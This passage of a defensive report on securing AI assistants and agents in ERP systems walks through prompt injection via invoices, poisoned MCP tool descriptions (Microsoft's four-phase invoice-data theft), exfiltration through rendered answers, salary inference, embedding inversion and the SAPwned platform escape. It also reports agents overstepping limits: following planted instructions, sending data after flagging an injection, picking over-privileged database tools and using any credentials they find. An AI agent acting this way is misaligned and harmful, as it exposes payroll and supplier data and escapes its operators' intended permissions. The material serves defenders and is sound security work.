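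An agent that answers suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices would have the same three ingredients. Zenity recommends specifying exactly which addresses may trigger an agent. This would block strangers, but not the outsider behind the €48,200 invoice, who writes from the supplier's real mailbox.

An agent that can send only internal email may still leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. That data could include links that let anyone download a file from the user's OneDrive without logging in.

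A company should choose what to remove based on the assistant's job. A payroll assistant needs salaries but rarely needs text from outsiders, so the company can exclude external email and application documents from its sources. An assistant for supplier invoices has to read outside text, so it makes more sense to remove its access to payroll and other suppliers' contracts, and to block outside pictures, links and unapproved emails.

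### When the browser runs the answer

A page that runs an assistant's answer as web code can expose much more data than the assistant has read. In Positive Security's test of its bank's AI assistant, the browser ran hostile text as code, which loaded a larger program from an outside server, used the customer's session to request data from the bank and sent the result out. The test retrieved only an email address, but the page did not restrict what else the code could request. The bank had no content security policy to block the outside program, so the second login factor for payments was the main remaining obstacle to emptying the account.

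If an ERP assistant had this flaw, the attacker could do whatever the employee can do in the browser. For a payroll administrator, that could include opening salary records the assistant has no permission to read. The bank also automatically forwarded one test conversation to a human support worker. The same code might have run on that worker's screen, though Positive Security did not test this.

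Encoding the answers, as the bank apparently now does, prevents this only if the encoding happens before the browser receives any text. SearchLeak showed that cleaning up the finished answer is too late if the page displays the answer word by word. Varonis also recommends checking the list of permitted sites for services that fetch any address they are given, because such a service can pass data to an attacker.

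A customer usually can't change how a vendor's assistant displays its answers, but can easily test it. The customer puts a harmless image URL that points to one of its own servers into a document, asks the assistant to repeat the URL and checks whether the server receives a request. This shows whether the most basic protection works, but won't find a route as elaborate as the one through Bing.

### One salary from two averages

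An employee with a login may not need to trick the assistant at all. Suppose the assistant refuses to give individual salaries but will calculate averages for groups of at least five people. In September, the nine people in a department earn €61,000 on average. In October a new colleague joins, nobody else's pay changes, and the average rises to €62,400. Anyone who knows both averages can work out the newcomer's salary:

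10 × €62,400 − 9 × €61,000 = €624,000 − €549,000 = €75,000

Both groups are well above the minimum size, and each answer is harmless by itself. The employee doesn't have to wait a month, because the assistant could calculate one average for the whole department and another for everyone hired before October.

Rounding gives limited protection. If the assistant rounds to the nearest €1,000, it reports €61,000 and €62,000, and a user can still work out that the newcomer earns between €61,500 and €80,500. Rounding protects salaries better in larger groups, because the calculation multiplies the rounding error by the number of people.

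The assistant could also record each user's questions and refuse any about a group that differs from an earlier one by only a few people. But two colleagues can still compare their answers, and one of the averages they need may already be in a monthly report. Tracking everything that users might combine soon becomes impractical.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy solves this by adding random noise to each result, in an amount that hides any single person's contribution. Let *D* and *D′* be two payroll tables that are identical except for one person's record, and let *Q* be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. *Q* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of tables and every set *S* of possible answers,

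*P*(*Q*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε · *P*(*Q*(*D′*) is in *S*)

With ε = 1, changing one person's salary to any other permitted salary can make any answer at most 2.72 times as likely, so the answer provides little evidence about that person. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the other salaries, as in the example above.

For an average, the calculation is simple. If the company caps salaries at €150,000 and has *n* employees in the group, changing one salary can move the average by at most €150,000/*n*. The software draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale to

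*b* = €150,000 / (*n* · ε)

The scale is also the average size of the error. With ε = 1, this gives the following results:

| People in the group | Noise scale | 95% of answers are within about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €15,000 | €45,000 |
| 100 | €1,500 | €4,500 |
| 2,000 | €75 | €225 |

Noise of about €75 hardly matters in an average over 2,000 employees. For ten employees, the noise is about €15,000 and the answer is close to useless, since a true average of €62,400 could easily come out as €45,000 or €80,000. Isolating one salary is equally difficult in both cases, because the attacker has to multiply the average by the number of people, which also multiplies the noise, to about €150,000 either way.

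Repeated questions weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up. An employee who asked for the average of the ten salaries 100 times, with new noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the typical error to about €2,000. The software should therefore store each answer and return it whenever someone repeats the question. It should also limit the total ε across all questions. If a company allows ε = 1 for a whole year and publishes an average every month, each report gets ε = 1/12. The noise scale then rises to €900 for 2,000 employees, which is still acceptable for most purposes, and to €180,000 for ten employees.

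The cap also makes the average too low, because a director who earns €400,000 counts as earning €150,000. Raising the cap would correct this but add more noise to every answer.

Differential privacy is suitable for pay statistics about large groups. It can't protect a payslip, an invoice or a ledger balance, because these have to be exact. For small departments, the sensible choice is often to report no average.

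### What trained models and search indexes retain

The assistant described so far looks up records when a user asks a question. Models can also retain records from their training data. Storing training data closely enough to reproduce it is called memorisation.

*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated how much models can store by training them on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with one billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes. A list of 2,000 employees with 100 characters each takes up only 0.2 megabytes, so a company can't assume that its payroll is too large to memorise. In the same study, models memorised less of each example once the training data exceeded their capacity, because they began to learn general patterns instead. A single payslip is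 therefore probably safer among billions of documents than in a small data set that the model sees many times.

Memorisation matters if a company trains its own model on payslips, HR emails or contracts, or if it lets a vendor use its documents to improve a model that other customers share. Every user gets the same model, so the ERP system's permissions don't apply to what the model has learned. Deleting the original record doesn't remove it from the model either. Memorisation is not the main worry for an assistant that only retrieves payroll records and never trains on them.

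Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker already has a record and tries to find out only whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that the record was among them. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran a demanding version of this attack on language models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attack scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

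For most ERP models, membership in the training data isn't secret, since a company's payroll model obviously learned from the company's employees. Membership becomes sensitive if the selection of people reveals something about them, as with a model trained only on employees under investigation or on long-term sick leave. If 50 of 2,000 employees are in such a data set, and an attack flags 30% of them and 10% of everyone else, it flags 15 people correctly and 195 wrongly. A flagged employee then has only a 7% chance of being in the data set, but that is still almost three times the 2.5% chance for a randomly chosen employee.

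These figures can understate how much small models leak. A random forest's confidence scores, for example, may reveal which rows it was trained on, because its trees tend to reproduce their training labels. A company can reduce the risk by showing users a decision or a rough category instead of an exact score. It can also use differential privacy, which limits each example's influence during training and adds noise to the model's updates. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training data can correctly flag at most 2.7% of those in it. Differential privacy lowers accuracy, probably most for rare cases such as fraud.

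Table models such as SAP-RPT can disclose rows more directly because they receive labelled examples with each request. If the examples include colleagues' salaries, an employee could describe a colleague's job, age and location and ask the model to predict the salary. If one example matches that description exactly, the prediction may well be close to the real salary. The function that returns the most influential rows would also show which examples the prediction was based on. A user who isn't allowed to see the example rows should therefore not receive those rows or predictions based on them.

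Search indexes store embeddings, which preserve much of the original text even though they look like meaningless numbers. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can extract information from embeddings without knowing which model produced them. The method translates unknown embeddings into those of a familiar model, from which software can reconstruct some of the content. In tests on corporate emails, this revealed information from up to 80% of the documents for some pairs of models. The method recovered partial content rather than exact copies, so a subject such as a planned dismissal is at greater risk than a long account number.

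A search index can expose confidential records to someone who obtains it without the documents, for example from a backup or an outside company that hosts the search service. The index needs the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates as the HR files behind it. If HR deletes a salary list, the software should also delete the list's passages and embeddings, including those in old copies of the index.

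## Attacks through connectors, AI platforms and the software underneath

Access rules on payroll tables and search indexes protect records only if the software around the model works as intended, and much of that software comes from other companies. An attacker who can change a connector, the platform that hosts the model or the database underneath may be able to reach the records without sending an invoice or questioning an assistant.

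### How an agent learns what a tool does

An agent doesn't know in advance what a company's connectors can do. When a session starts, its software asks each MCP server, the program behind a connector, for a list of tools. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the reply contains each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments that the tool accepts. In simplified form, a tool that checks bank accounts might return this:

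```
name: check_bank_account
description: Checks whether a bank account belongs to the
  named supplier. Use before entering a new account.
arguments: supplier_name, country, account_number
```

The agent's software copies this text into the context window, next to the operator's instructions. The model uses the text to decide when to call the tool and which values to send. If the connector's developer changes the last sentence of the description to "Use for every invoice", the agent will probably start sending every supplier's account number to the tool, even though nobody at the company has changed the agent, its model or its permissions. Microsoft therefore advises companies to treat tool descriptions like system prompts.

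A malicious tool description can also affect other connectors' tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites an earlier attack, with a success rate of 84.2%, in which a poisoned tool's description misdirected the agent even though the agent never called the tool.

### Microsoft's example of an altered invoice tool

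In June 2026, Microsoft described how an attacker could use a tool description to steal invoice data. In its example, a finance team has built an agent in Copilot Studio that helps analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can read the supplier master record, use Outlook and call an outside MCP server that checks bank details against a reference database. The person responsible for the service approved the outside server, but nobody did a separate security review. The attack then has four phases:

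1. A developer publishes an update to the outside server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now contains hidden instructions. They tell the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its request, supposedly to help detect fraud.
2. The agent receives the new description automatically. In some configurations, nobody has to approve such a change.
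3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent follows the description, collects the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends the summary along with the bank details.
4. The server returns a plausible result and passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer, and the default settings may not raise an alert.

Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and names no victim. It says such techniques have appeared in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but gives no numbers.

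The data leaves through the tool call, so blocking external images and unapproved emails would not stop the theft. A fraudster could use the list of unpaid invoices to see which suppliers are expecting money, how much and when, and so know which €48,200 invoice to imitate. The same server, which the company added to check bank details, could then falsely confirm that the fraudster's account belongs to the supplier.

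### How often poisoned descriptions work

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The tests used general agent tasks and planted secrets, and none involved an ERP system. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests, but the successes varied in severity. In 64.9% of them, the only evidence was that the agent had made the call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted the attacker's server. In the remaining 12.1%, the server received a secret, so theft was confirmed in just under 3% of all tests.

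The choice of model affected attack success much more than the framework did. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a description as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't prove that the agent refused.

Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time against nine of the twelve frameworks, and none of the twelve had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate of 16.6% because it happens to reject two tools with the same name. The researchers sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, who rejected all of them. A company that builds its own finance agent should therefore assume that the framework will pass on whatever a connector sends.

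Eight older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, did far worse in *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Attacks that altered a familiar tool succeeded in 95.2% of cases, compared with 82.8% for attacks that added a new one. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trust familiar tools more, but the two kinds of attack were also disguised with different wording, which may explain some of the gap. A filter lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o only from 99.7% to 84.4% and did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

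### Connectors that change without notice

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host. Most of these were probably routine moves, but neither the registry nor the customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether a tool description like the one in Microsoft's example has changed.

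It is unclear how many public connectors are malicious. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns of poisoned descriptions and found none, though the search could not detect disguised text. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 running servers and listed 47 under tool poisoning. The two studies looked at different things, and a finding in a risk category is not a confirmed attack. Kraishan's result suggests that crude poisoning is rare in the registry. But a company's risk depends mostly on the few connectors it uses, and a developer could make one of those malicious after years of safe operation.

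### Pinning, review and outgoing values

Pinning means that the company keeps using the exact version it approved. For a connector that it runs itself, it can install a fixed version and turn off automatic updates. It can also store a hash of each tool's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. Ordinary code then compares fingerprints at every connection:

hash(name, description, arguments) = approved hash

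If the two sides differ, the code blocks the tool until someone reviews the change. MCP itself doesn't do this. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that a user's consent applies only to the tool's name, so a server can keep the name and change everything else.

The reviewer needs to see the raw text of a tool's description, because it can contain invisible characters that the model reads. *MCP-38* (2026) lists zero-width spaces among the common tricks. A reviewer should be suspicious of any description that tells the agent to read records the tool doesn't need. Automatic scanning can help but isn't enough alone. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, a scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and also 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

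Reviews take time because honest developers change their tools often. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were no longer supported. Comparing every hash takes almost no computing time and doesn't require a company to predict which connectors will change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested predictions based on past changes, using the short summaries in the public registry. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes found only about 20% of the known servers whose summaries changed next.

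An allowlist limits which connectors an agent can use. Microsoft recommends approving individual publishers and servers and enabling only the tools the agent needs. A tool added by an update then stays off. But in Microsoft's example, the altered server was already on the list, so the allowlist alone would not have helped.

Inspecting the outgoing values would have been more effective. A bank-account check needs only a supplier name, a country and an account number, so ordinary code can reject a request that contains anything else. Length limits also help, since an international account number has at most 34 characters, too few for a summary of thirty invoices. Free-text fields such as "comments" are the weak point, and the company should remove them or leave them empty. Microsoft also sells a tool that searches outgoing requests for sensitive data, but a fixed list of fields is simpler and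 harder to get around.

None of these checks can detect a change to a connector's code if the connector runs on somebody else's server. The operator can leave the name, the description and the requested values the same, so the tool could start returning false results and the hash would still match.

### What a signature proves

Software publishers often sign their releases so that customers can check who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. A signature doesn't show what the software does with a customer's data. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool first processes a salary sheet and secretly keeps a copy. Later the agent gives it an invoice, which the tool is allowed to send to an outside text-recognition service, and the tool adds the salary sheet to the same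 request.

The team ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that controls which files and destinations a connector may use. In its strongest configuration, the defence blocked direct transfers to an unlisted host in every trial, but the salary data still got out every time because the tool sent it to a permitted destination. Similarly, in a test of 91 malicious variants, a list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that used the attacker's own host but none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

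Aun and colleagues propose running each call in fresh, temporary copies of the tool and giving each copy only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs, and calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Restarting the tool after every call would remove the stored salary sheet, but wouldn't help if the agent passed the sheet and the invoice in the same call. Most companies can't yet buy this kind of isolation, but they can run one copy of a connector for payroll and another for supplier documents, each with access only to its own files.

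The packages developers use to build connectors and ERP extensions carry a similar risk. ERP Today's *SAP Security Patch Day May 2026 Shows Risk Beyond Core Applications* (2026) reports that attackers compromised four packages for SAP developers on 29 April. The malicious versions stole passwords and keys for code repositories, cloud services and build systems. The malware could also hide in project files used by the programming tools VS Code and Claude Code and start again when somebody opened the project, so replacing the packages was not enough. The security firm Orca warned that attackers in a related wave could use valid credentials to publish malicious packages from a legitimate build system, so the official record of a package's origin would look correct.

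SAP gave its note on the packages a severity score of 0.0, while a specialist at the security firm SecurityBridge called the problem a 10.0. A company that sorts security notes by score would have read this one last. Developers can reduce the risk by installing exact package versions with known hashes and waiting a few days before adopting a new version. After a compromise, they have to replace every credential that the affected computers could read.

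A company that runs its own copy of a model should check the file's hash. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the company tested, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. Some file formats can also run code when software loads them, so it is safer to use a format that holds only the model's numbers. A company that uses a hosted model never sees the file and has to rely on the provider's version name. It should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat its own security tests before moving to the next version.

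### Why an AI platform runs customers' code

A conventional cloud ERP system can largely restrict customers to functions the vendor has written. An AI platform can't, because each customer needs a different program to load data, train a model and save the results. The platform therefore has to run untrusted code on shared computers while keeping customers isolated from one another.

Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, describes how this separation failed in SAP AI Core, the service on which SAP's customers train and run models. The researchers from Wiz, a cloud security firm, signed up as ordinary customers and submitted a training job. SAP ran it in a container, a closed-off environment within a shared cluster of computers. Several layers should have kept the researchers inside it:

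| Layer | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Rules for container settings | They refused administrator rights but allowed the job to run under the same user ID as the network proxy |
| Network proxy that blocked internal traffic | It exempted its own user ID, so the job could reach the internal network |
| Access checks on internal services | Six file stores and the service that installs software on the cluster required no login |
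| Protection of stored keys | The logging service and the installation service revealed keys to other systems |

The file stores contained training data and code, sorted by customer. The installation service also accepted commands, and Wiz used it to start a container with full control of the cluster. An attacker with that control could have read or changed other customers' models and data, or altered a model's answers. With the keys to SAP's internal software stores, an attacker could have changed the platform itself, and those changes could have spread to more customers.

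The platform also held credentials that customers had stored to connect AI Core with their other systems. In Wiz's own account, for example, the researchers could read the keys to a cloud storage account and an SAP database in plain text. If a company trains a model on its ledger, an attacker with such a key could get the ledger data without logging in to the ERP system.

Wiz reported the flaws in January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed keys in February, but Wiz got around that fix twelve days later with two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May, and according to Wiz no customer data was compromised.

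The main cause was that the internal services trusted anybody who could reach them, so little else protected them once the network barrier failed. Wiz concludes that better protection for these services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. It had already investigated two other AI platforms, Hugging Face and Replicate, and sees weak isolation as an industry-wide problem.

A customer can't inspect these layers but can limit what a break-in would expose. It can give the platform a key that reads only the training data, not the whole database, and withdraw it when training ends. It can also ask the vendor for independent test results. Adversa AI's *SAP Joule Agent Security Risks* says no one has published an independent attack test of the application layer of Joule, SAP's assistant. The same page gives two different overall scores for Joule, so its ratings deserve some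 caution.

### Ordinary flaws beneath the model

An attacker who can rewrite ERP tables controls the data the models read. Changing a few rows can alter a cash forecast, make a table model misjudge an invoice or give an assistant a false payment policy to quote. It can also defeat the best checks on the €48,200 invoice. If the attacker has already put the new account number in the supplier master record, the number on the invoice will match it. If the attacker has also changed the supplier's phone number there, a clerk who calls to confirm the new account will reach the attacker. A company should keep a copy of suppliers' phone numbers that nobody can edit through the ERP system.

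Two SAP SQL injection flaws from spring 2026 show how an ordinary user might get this far. ERP Today's *SAP Security Patch Day April 2026* (2026) describes the first, CVE-2026-27681, in SAP Business Planning and Consolidation and SAP Business Warehouse. An upload function did not check permissions properly, so any user with a login could run arbitrary commands on the underlying database. The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. These systems hold planning and consolidation figures, so false numbers could distort a model's forecasts and mislead the managers who rely on them.

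The second flaw, CVE-2026-34260, scored 9.6 and affected Enterprise Search in S/4HANA, SAP's main ERP system. ERP Today reports that a user with few permissions could insert database commands through an input field, and describes the danger as disclosure and disruption rather than false records. Even perfect permission checks in an AI assistant would not prevent this attack, because the attacker bypasses the assistant and queries the database directly. SAP has released fixes for both flaws.

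A flaw that attackers can exploit only after logging in is still a risk, because employees already have logins and criminals steal them. An AI agent with its own account also has a login, so hidden instructions could in principle lead it to exploit such a flaw if one of its tools can reach the affected function.

The PeopleSoft intrusions required no login. PeopleSoft is an older Oracle product that many universities, public bodies and large employers use for HR, payroll and finance. Mandiant's *ShinyHunters Targets Education Sector with Oracle PeopleSoft Exploit* (2026) reports that the extortion group ShinyHunters attacked PeopleSoft systems between 27 May and 9 June. The activity matched a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on the server (CVE-2026-35273), which Oracle announced only on 10 June. Mandiant, Google's security unit, warned more than 100 organisations with potentially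 vulnerable systems. Some blocked the attack, while others later found their data on the group's website. Cal OES's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation Impacting Oracle PeopleSoft Enterprise PeopleTools* (2026) notes that the attackers claimed to have taken data from close to 300 PeopleSoft installations.

In September the group returned to attack organisations that had used a workaround instead of installing Oracle's fix. Greig (2026), in *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns*, reports that the attackers had adapted to the published advice and placed remote-control programs on dozens of systems. They took over the whole operating system in some cases and reached application data and database connection details in others. Mandiant urged PeopleSoft users to search their database logs for queries on HR and payroll tables.

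Criminals can use stolen payroll data to steal wages. Human Resources Director's *Major HR system hacked again as criminals slip past summer fixes* (2026) reports that Nissan warned employees in four countries that their Social Security numbers and bank details might be among the stolen data. Nissan now lets employees change the bank account that receives their pay only from the company's network. This rule is sensible whether a criminal makes the request directly or misleads an AI agent into making it.

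None of these reports on PeopleSoft describes an attack on an AI component. But an intruder with the database's connection details can read the tables without going through an AI assistant, and can change them if the database account has write permission.

### AI agents as the intruders

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to break into business software at Anthropic, as part of Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic's Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in. They got in through third-party software for sales, HR and IT, and reached employees' pay, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

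Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of these systems, but said that Cathedral never reached customer conversations, source code or its models' weights. Anthropic also said that it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. If so, the 12 hours don't cover the whole effort. Neither company has named the software involved, so it is unknown whether any of it was an ERP system.

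These attackers used AI but did not attack an AI component. Microsoft's altered invoice tool is the opposite case, because it targets an AI component and a human developer could write its false description without AI. The two kinds of attack require different defences. Reviewing tool descriptions or choosing a model that resists prompt injection would not have kept Cathedral's agents out of the HR software. Fixing known flaws, limiting what each outside product can reach and watching for unusual access work against both human and AI intruders, but a company has less time to do these things when attackers use AI. SAP publishes security fixes once a month, and some PeopleSoft customers had still not installed Oracle's fix after three months.

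## Limiting what AI components may read and change

A company can decide in advance what each AI component may read and change, even though it can't predict which flaw an attacker will use next. If the agent that reads the €48,200 invoice has no permission to edit bank account details, it can't change them, whether the instruction comes from hidden text or from an altered connector.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

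Every request to an ERP system runs under an account, and the system checks what that account may do. An AI agent can act with the rights of the person making the request, use one service account for all users, or have its own identity.

Oracle's *Identity propagation, agent-team building blocks, security personas, and layered controls* gives an example of an agent limited to the user's own access rights. When a manager asks about a team member, the agent requests the record with the token from the manager's login, and Oracle's software applies the same checks as if the manager had opened the page. If the manager asks about someone outside the team, the agent returns only what the manager could already see.

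When an AI agent acts with a user's permissions, a planted instruction can reach everything the user can, whether that is one team's records for a warehouse manager or everyone's pay for a payroll administrator. In *What to Know Before Deploying AI Agents in Dynamics 365*, Guthrie warns that agents in Microsoft's ERP system for larger companies inherit any excess rights of the user who calls them. Agents can also bring up information that the user was always allowed to see but had never found. The log may show only the user's name, so if a malicious invoice caused a clerk's agent to change a bank account, the change would look like the clerk's own work.

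If an AI agent uses one shared service account, a planted instruction can make it act with the combined access of all its users, and the log shows the same account for every request. According to an SAP guide for developers, the usual login between two applications identifies the calling application, not the person using it. An investigator would have to match timestamps across several logs to find out whose request led to a change.

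An agent with its own identity can receive rights that last for a single task. When the invoice arrives, a login service could issue a token like this:

```
agent: invoice-entry
on behalf of: accounts payable
may read: email 88213, supplier 10387, order 4500071
may create: one draft invoice
expires: in 10 minutes
```

With these limits, a planted instruction could make the agent disclose a few records about one supplier or spoil one draft, and staff could use the log to trace the agent, task and department involved. The weak point is the choice of supplier, because if the software takes the supplier's name from the invoice, an attacker can write a competitor's name there and gain access to the competitor's records.

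Few systems issue rights this narrow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no widely adopted way to express a task's purpose so that other systems can enforce it. A typical permission to send email, for example, specifies neither the recipient nor the reason. Most companies will have to make do with narrow roles and tokens that expire quickly.

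The safest design combines the limits:

allowed actions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ rights for this task

The sign ∩ means that an action has to appear in every set. An agent that watches a mailbox has no user when it acts, so the formula no longer includes a user's rights. The company has to keep the agent's own rights especially narrow, because an attacker who plants an instruction can use all of them.

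### What the ERP vendors document

All four vendors describe a way to keep an agent within its user's rights, but they differ in how agents work unattended.

| Vendor | When a person asks | When the agent works unattended | Point to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | A subset of the user's rights | The agent's own identity | SAP planned the check between agents and their tools for the second half of 2026 |
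| Oracle | The user's login token | A service account can run scheduled workflows | Builders' rights cover a whole type of resource, not single tools |
| Workday | The overlap of the user's rights and the agent's skills | The agent's own rights | Tokens for outside agents last four hours, and customers can't change this |
| Microsoft (Dynamics 365) | The user's security role | The role that the company gives the agent | The ERP connector offers nearly every function that the role allows |

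Logs deserve as much attention as access rights. SAP (2026) says its log records which agent acted, for whom, what it was allowed to do at the time, and what it did or tried to do. According to Workday's *Agent Security*, a change an agent makes for a user appears under both names, while a change by an unattended agent appears under the agent's name alone.

A company may need records from more than one vendor to find out which sentence in a conversation with an AI agent led to a change. VentureBeat's *The AI agent bottleneck isn't model performance, it's permissions* reports that employees can reach Workday's self-service agent through Google's Gemini. Gemini keeps the interaction logs, and Workday keeps the main audit trail.

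The vendors' descriptions don't prove that the limits work in a particular installation. Oracle suggests a test in which a manager asks the agent about a worker outside the manager's part of the company. The test is worth repeating after every change to roles or connectors.

### The confused deputy

A permission check tests whether an account may perform an action, usually without information about who originally requested it. The confused deputy problem arises when a program uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority, and the check passes because the program itself is authorised.

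*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of account and data:

(employee, salaries) ∉ *R*, but (agent, salaries) ∈ *R*

When an AI agent uses a shared service account, the HR system checks only the agent's permissions. An employee could therefore use the agent to read or change records that the employee isn't allowed to access. Passing the employee's rights through to the HR system solves this problem, because the system then checks the employee's permissions instead.

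Planted instructions are harder to deal with. Suppose a clerk has the right to edit suppliers' bank details, and an agent uses the clerk's rights to enter an outsider's invoice. If text hidden in the invoice makes the agent change a supplier's bank details, every check passes because the clerk and the agent are allowed to edit them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that has genuine authority but uses it in a way nobody intended. The company can prevent the change by not letting the agent edit bank details when it enters invoices.

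A limit on what an agent may read or change can get lost when one agent passes work to another. In an example by Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment tool accepts the finance agent's valid login.

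*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes that an agent may pass on some or all of its rights for a task but never add any. The finance agent would then receive only the right to read invoices, and the payment would fail. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, because a task that needs more rights has to go back to the user.

### A trip for $0

Tenable's December 2025 test shows how a useful permission can cover far more than its builder intended. The researchers built a travel agent in Copilot Studio and filled its database with invented customers. They gave the agent an "update item" action so that customers could change their travel dates or the number of guests. That action could write to every field of a booking, including the price. A short prompt injection changed the price from $1,000 to $0.

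The action for reading bookings had a similar problem. It returned one booking at a time, but when the researchers asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent repeated the action and disclosed the card details in all three. SecurityBrief reports that the agent had explicit instructions to verify a customer's identity before sharing or changing anything. Those instructions were only text in the model's context, and no code enforced them.

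A purchasing agent might let suppliers confirm delivery dates through a general tool for updating purchase orders, which can also change prices. Suppose an order covers 100 parts at €482 each, or €48,200 in total. A supplier who gets the agent to raise the price to €582 can then invoice €58,200. The three-way match passes because the invoice agrees with the altered order and the goods have arrived. Many companies require a new approval when an order's price changes, and they should check that this rule also covers changes by agents.

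A narrower tool removes the opportunity:

```
Too broad:  update_order(order_number, field, new_value)
Better:     confirm_delivery(order_line, date)
```

The code behind the second tool should also check that the order belongs to the logged-in supplier. Tenable recommends limiting write access to specific fields, even if a company must split its data store to do so. The drawback is that developers have to build and maintain a separate tool for each task.

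Microsoft's connector for Dynamics 365 is more general. Its tools create, read, update and delete records, open forms and press buttons, so an agent can do almost anything a person with the same role can do. The connector shows the agent only the fields and actions that its role permits, so the role determines whether the agent can change a price, for example. It also leaves out the forms for managing users, security roles and segregation of duties, so an agent can't use them to give itself more rights. Microsoft also lets developers add their own narrow actions, which a company could use instead of giving an invoice agent general write access.

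### Models often choose the more powerful tool

In tests without any attack, models often chose a powerful tool when a more modest one was enough. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests involving email, online shops and files, along with tools of varying power. When the models chose tools for an assigned job, their choices went beyond what the job needed in 44% to 61% of cases. The benchmark deliberately makes the broader tools more convenient, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

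In an HR task from *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to record a new manager for an employee. It can use three normal tools, which run the usual checks and notify the people concerned, or three powerful ones, such as one that changes the database directly and skips those checks. Each normal tool fails once with a temporary error and works on the second try. Many agents turn to a powerful tool instead of trying again.

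The team then labelled each tool with its level of privilege, which reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. When the team also told the models to prefer the least powerful tool, the best combination of model and settings completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. In the remaining tasks, the agent either used a powerful tool or failed to finish. The labels are easy to add and worth including, but it is safer to remove the direct database tool from the agent. The agent may then fail when the HR system is down, and somebody will have to restart the task later.

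SAP warns in a July 2026 slide presentation that agents use every credential they find to complete a task. An old password in a configuration file can therefore give an agent rights that nobody meant to assign, even if no attacker is involved.

### Duties that one agent should not combine

Segregation of duties applies to agents for the same reason it applies to clerks. If one agent can carry out both steps in any row below, an attacker needs to mislead only that agent.

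| First step | Second step | What the pair would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank account | Release a payment | Paying a real invoice to a thief |
| Create a supplier | Approve its invoices | Paying a company that does no work |
| Create or change a purchase order | Record the receipt of goods | Paying for goods that never arrived |
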